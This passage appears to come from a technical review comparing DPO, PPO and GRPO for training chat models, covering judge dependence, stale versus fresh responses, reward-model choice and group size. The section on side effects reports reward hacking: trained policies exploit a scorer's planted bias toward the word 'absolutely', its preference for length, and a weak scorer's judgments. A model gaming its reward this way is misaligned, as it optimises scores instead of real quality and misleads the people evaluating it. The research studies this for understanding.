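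The training responses don't have to come from the latest version of the policy. Semi-online DPO did about as well as online DPO on three of the four measures, even when the model generating the responses was synced with the policy only every 10 updates. On the fourth, Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, it scored 7 points lower than online DPO.

The ranking of the two online methods depends on the judge. On Arena-Hard, online DPO leads by 5.1 points when GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, while GRPO leads by 3.9 when GPT-4o is. The 95% intervals don't overlap in either case, so the choice of test prompts is unlikely to explain the reversal, though the intervals don't include variation between training runs. *LSC-DPO* (2026) used the newer GPT-4.1 to judge the Llama-3-8B models released with SimPO, and the ranking also differed substantially from earlier reports.

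Response length is a weak point of the study. Answers generally grew longer in the online and semi-online runs because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. To limit this, Lanchantin and colleagues used a length-adjusted reward to choose each run's final version, but they don't report average lengths for the chat models. Length may therefore explain part of the gain on Arena-Hard. It is less likely to explain the gains of 23 and 30 points on AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for length.

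*WildReward* (2026) supports the finding on fresh data. Online DPO clearly improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, while offline DPO barely improved it.

Tsai and colleagues got the opposite result: online DPO ended below both offline DPO and the starting model. They tuned only its learning rate and draw no conclusion about the method from these runs. Tuning could well explain the conflict. Lanchantin and colleagues also saw DPO runs suddenly diverge and had to adjust other optimizer settings to keep training stable.

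### DPO, PPO and GRPO with the same scorer

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) found in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* that GRPO beat DPO in every comparison, which seems at first to contradict the finding that online DPO and GRPO perform alike. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with DPO, PPO and GRPO on about 7,500 WildChat prompts, with eight responses per prompt and a Skywork reward model to score them.

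They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2 and two newer benchmarks. WildBench has 1,024 real user requests, each with its own checklist for the judge, and scores run from −100 to 100. Arena-Hard v2 has 500 difficult requests and adjusts for the style of the answers. The table shows the average of the three scores for models that answer directly, without writing out their reasoning first. All had first learned from 6,000 example answers:

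| Model | Before preference training | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 19.3 | 25.2 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 19.0 | 26.5 | 31.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.5 | 26.1 | 37.4 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.1 | 21.3 | 28.6 | 31.8 |

However, the DPO runs were offline, using responses the model had generated before DPO began. Bhaskar and colleagues call these runs on-policy because the responses came from the model itself. PPO and GRPO trained on new responses throughout, so the gap between DPO and GRPO combines the effects of fresh data and the loss.

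PPO helps separate the effect of fresh responses from that of the group mean, because it used eight fresh responses per prompt but no group mean. Bhaskar and colleagues also trained a version of each model that reasons before answering, for eight comparisons in all. On average, PPO scored 7.4 points above DPO, and GRPO scored 4.3 points above PPO. Nearly two-thirds of GRPO's lead over DPO therefore appeared without a group mean. The rest may be a real advantage over PPO's extra network, but GRPO's lead over PPO varied from −1.6 to 10.2 points. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without reasoning, PPO had a length-controlled win rate of 50.9%, compared with 45.6% for GRPO and 37.2% for DPO.

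Different learning rates can't explain why DPO scored lower than GRPO. GRPO's rate was over three times DPO's on the two base models and the same as DPO's on the two Instruct models, yet the average gap was almost identical, at 11.9 and 11.6 points. DPO's $\beta$ of 0.1 was ten times the value Lanchantin and colleagues used for chat, which may have limited the policy's improvement.

Stale data did the most harm when the starting model was poor. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained the base models without any example answers, Llama's average without reasoning rose from −28.4 to 9.8 with GRPO but only to −24.0 with DPO. An untrained base model writes mostly bad answers, so DPO could only learn to prefer the better of two bad ones, while GRPO trained on responses that improved along with the policy. PPO, which also trains on fresh responses, reached 7.3 on Llama but fell from −19.8 to −22.0 on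 Qwen, so fresh data alone doesn't guarantee success.

The choice of reward model mattered more than the choice among the three algorithms. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced Skywork with ArmoRM, GRPO raised the Llama base model's average from 7.1 to only 8.8, compared with 32.1 under Skywork. They attribute this to ArmoRM being a weaker reward model. The scale of its scores may also have contributed. Skywork's scores had a standard deviation of about 13.6, and settings that suit such large rewards may make the reward too weak relative to the KL penalty when the scores have a narrower range. DPO doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

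### Side effects of following the scorer

Higher chat scores came with losses elsewhere. Bhaskar and colleagues also ran IFEval, which checks whether answers obey simple rules such as avoiding commas. Without reasoning, GRPO lowered the score by 8 to 14 points on three of the four models and raised it slightly on the fourth. DPO never changed it by more than 2 points. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drops to the reward model, which can't reliably detect whether an answer obeys such rules. If so, GRPO lost more than DPO because it moved further towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

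The results for mathematics conflict. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO on chat prompts lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems from 47.4% to 35.0%. Bhaskar and colleagues saw accuracy on the same set rise during preference training, from 28.8% to 36.2% with DPO and to 50.6% with GRPO. But their model had scored 45.2% before it was trained on example answers, so much of the rise only regained lost accuracy. The two studies also used different scorers, and neither compared online DPO and GRPO side by side on this set.

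Bhaskar and colleagues then biased the scorer by adding half a standard deviation to the score of any response that contained the word "absolutely". Within 100 updates, the share of GRPO's responses containing the word rose from 3% to 95%. Once nearly every response got the bonus, subtracting the group mean removed it, but by then the policy had already learned to use the word.

The scorer's real biases probably had similar effects. After GRPO with the ordinary Skywork scores, the Llama base model's answers were 166 words longer on average and had about seven more bullet points. Bhaskar and colleagues don't report the change in length for DPO or PPO, so it is unclear whether the group mean made this worse.

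Pairwise training on fresh responses is open to the same kind of exploitation. Oh and colleagues trained models to avoid harmful answers with online DPO and a weak scorer. The trained models often won more than 90% of comparisons with their starting versions when scored by that same scorer, while their average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points.

### Changing the group size

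There is little evidence that large groups help with open-ended tasks. In *Back to Basics*, going from two to four responses changed RLOO's win rate by +3.7, −3.9 and +1.9 points in the three settings. RAFT's win rate rose by 1.1 to 4.9 points across all three, which is expected because RAFT depends on having a good top response.

For pairwise training, Tsai and colleagues varied the number of responses sampled from the policy for each prompt from one to seven, and the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o changed by at most 2.1 points. Every group also included an answer from a stronger model, so even the smallest group had a good candidate for the preferred response. Without that answer, the number of samples might matter more.

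Other tests of group size come from tasks with checkable answers. On the competition problems, Lanchantin and colleagues' GRPO runs reached 55.7% with groups of four, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with twelve. The standard errors were above 1 point, so the results for eight and twelve are effectively equal. On a number puzzle, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that larger groups improved accuracy and kept the policy closer to the reference model, but required more compute.

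Lanchantin and colleagues also tested whether online DPO loses anything by discarding responses. They paired every right answer in a group with every wrong one and averaged the DPO losses, but the results hardly differed from training on one random pair. Adding GRPO's loss to this version made no substantial difference either. When responses are scored only as right or wrong, the unused ones seem to add little to a single fresh pair. The result might be different with graded scores, which also distinguish between middle responses.

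### Conflicting results from 2026

Several comparisons from 2026 disagree about which method wins. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) reports tests on dialogue in which two small groups of runs, one on Qwen and one on Gemma models, competed with the original Instruct version of each. The runs started from models that had first learned to imitate human answers. The win rates, excluding ties, were:

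| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 79.0 | 50.1 |
| Imitation, then DPO | 82.0 | 54.2 |
| Imitation, then training directly on a reward | 73.8 | 75.9 |

DPO had nearly the same effect on Qwen and Gemma, adding 3 or 4 points to the win rate that imitation had achieved. Training on the reward instead lowered Qwen's win rate by 5 points and raised Gemma's by 26, so DPO did better on Qwen and much worse on Gemma. The imitation-trained Qwen model already had a high win rate, which may have left less room for the reward to improve it. These win rates are against a common opponent, so they don't show how often one method would beat the other directly.

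Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models with shared code, mostly on school mathematics. At 1.5 billion parameters, a variant of GRPO reached 58.0% on GSM8K and DPO reached 49.1%. At 0.5 billion, DPO was slightly ahead, 34.0% to 32.5%. Li attributes the 9-point gap at the larger size to online training, but DPO differed from the GRPO variant in its loss as well as in using pairs collected in advance. On general benchmarks outside mathematics, the 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with different methods were within half a point of one another. Li's ranking on school mathematics is therefore a poor guide to open-ended chat.

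For a system that plans tasks from written instructions, *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a success rate of 21% with DPO and 18% with GRPO, a difference of nine instructions. The paper attributes this to reward sizes that varied between instructions, which would suit a method that only ranks plans for the same instruction. This explanation is unconvincing for standard GRPO, because its advantages don't depend on the level or scale of a group's scores. Chance alone could explain a difference of so few instructions.

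The choice can also affect which qualities improve, a difference that a single overall win rate would hide. In *Debate as Reward* (2026), models proposed scientific research ideas. Ideas from the GRPO-trained model scored higher than those from the PPO-trained model for novelty (4.14 to 3.56) and effectiveness (4.46 to 4.24), but lower for feasibility (3.82 to 4.09).

### Current practice

Developers use both kinds of training for general chat. The LLM-jp-4 team used DPO for its 2026 models, and DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1 on open-ended tasks as well as mathematics. Researchers now commonly use GRPO with a reward model as a starting point for new methods. For example, *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the baseline for chat training on Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, and its tests include Arena-Hard v2.

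Memory and training time are practical reasons to choose pairs even when the responses are fresh. Online DPO needs a scored group, like GRPO, but it takes less memory because it computes the update from only two responses. Semi-online DPO also saves time, because the model that generates the responses stays fixed for several updates and can process many prompts in parallel. According to Lanchantin and colleagues, this is especially attractive for large models, which need a lot of compute to generate responses.
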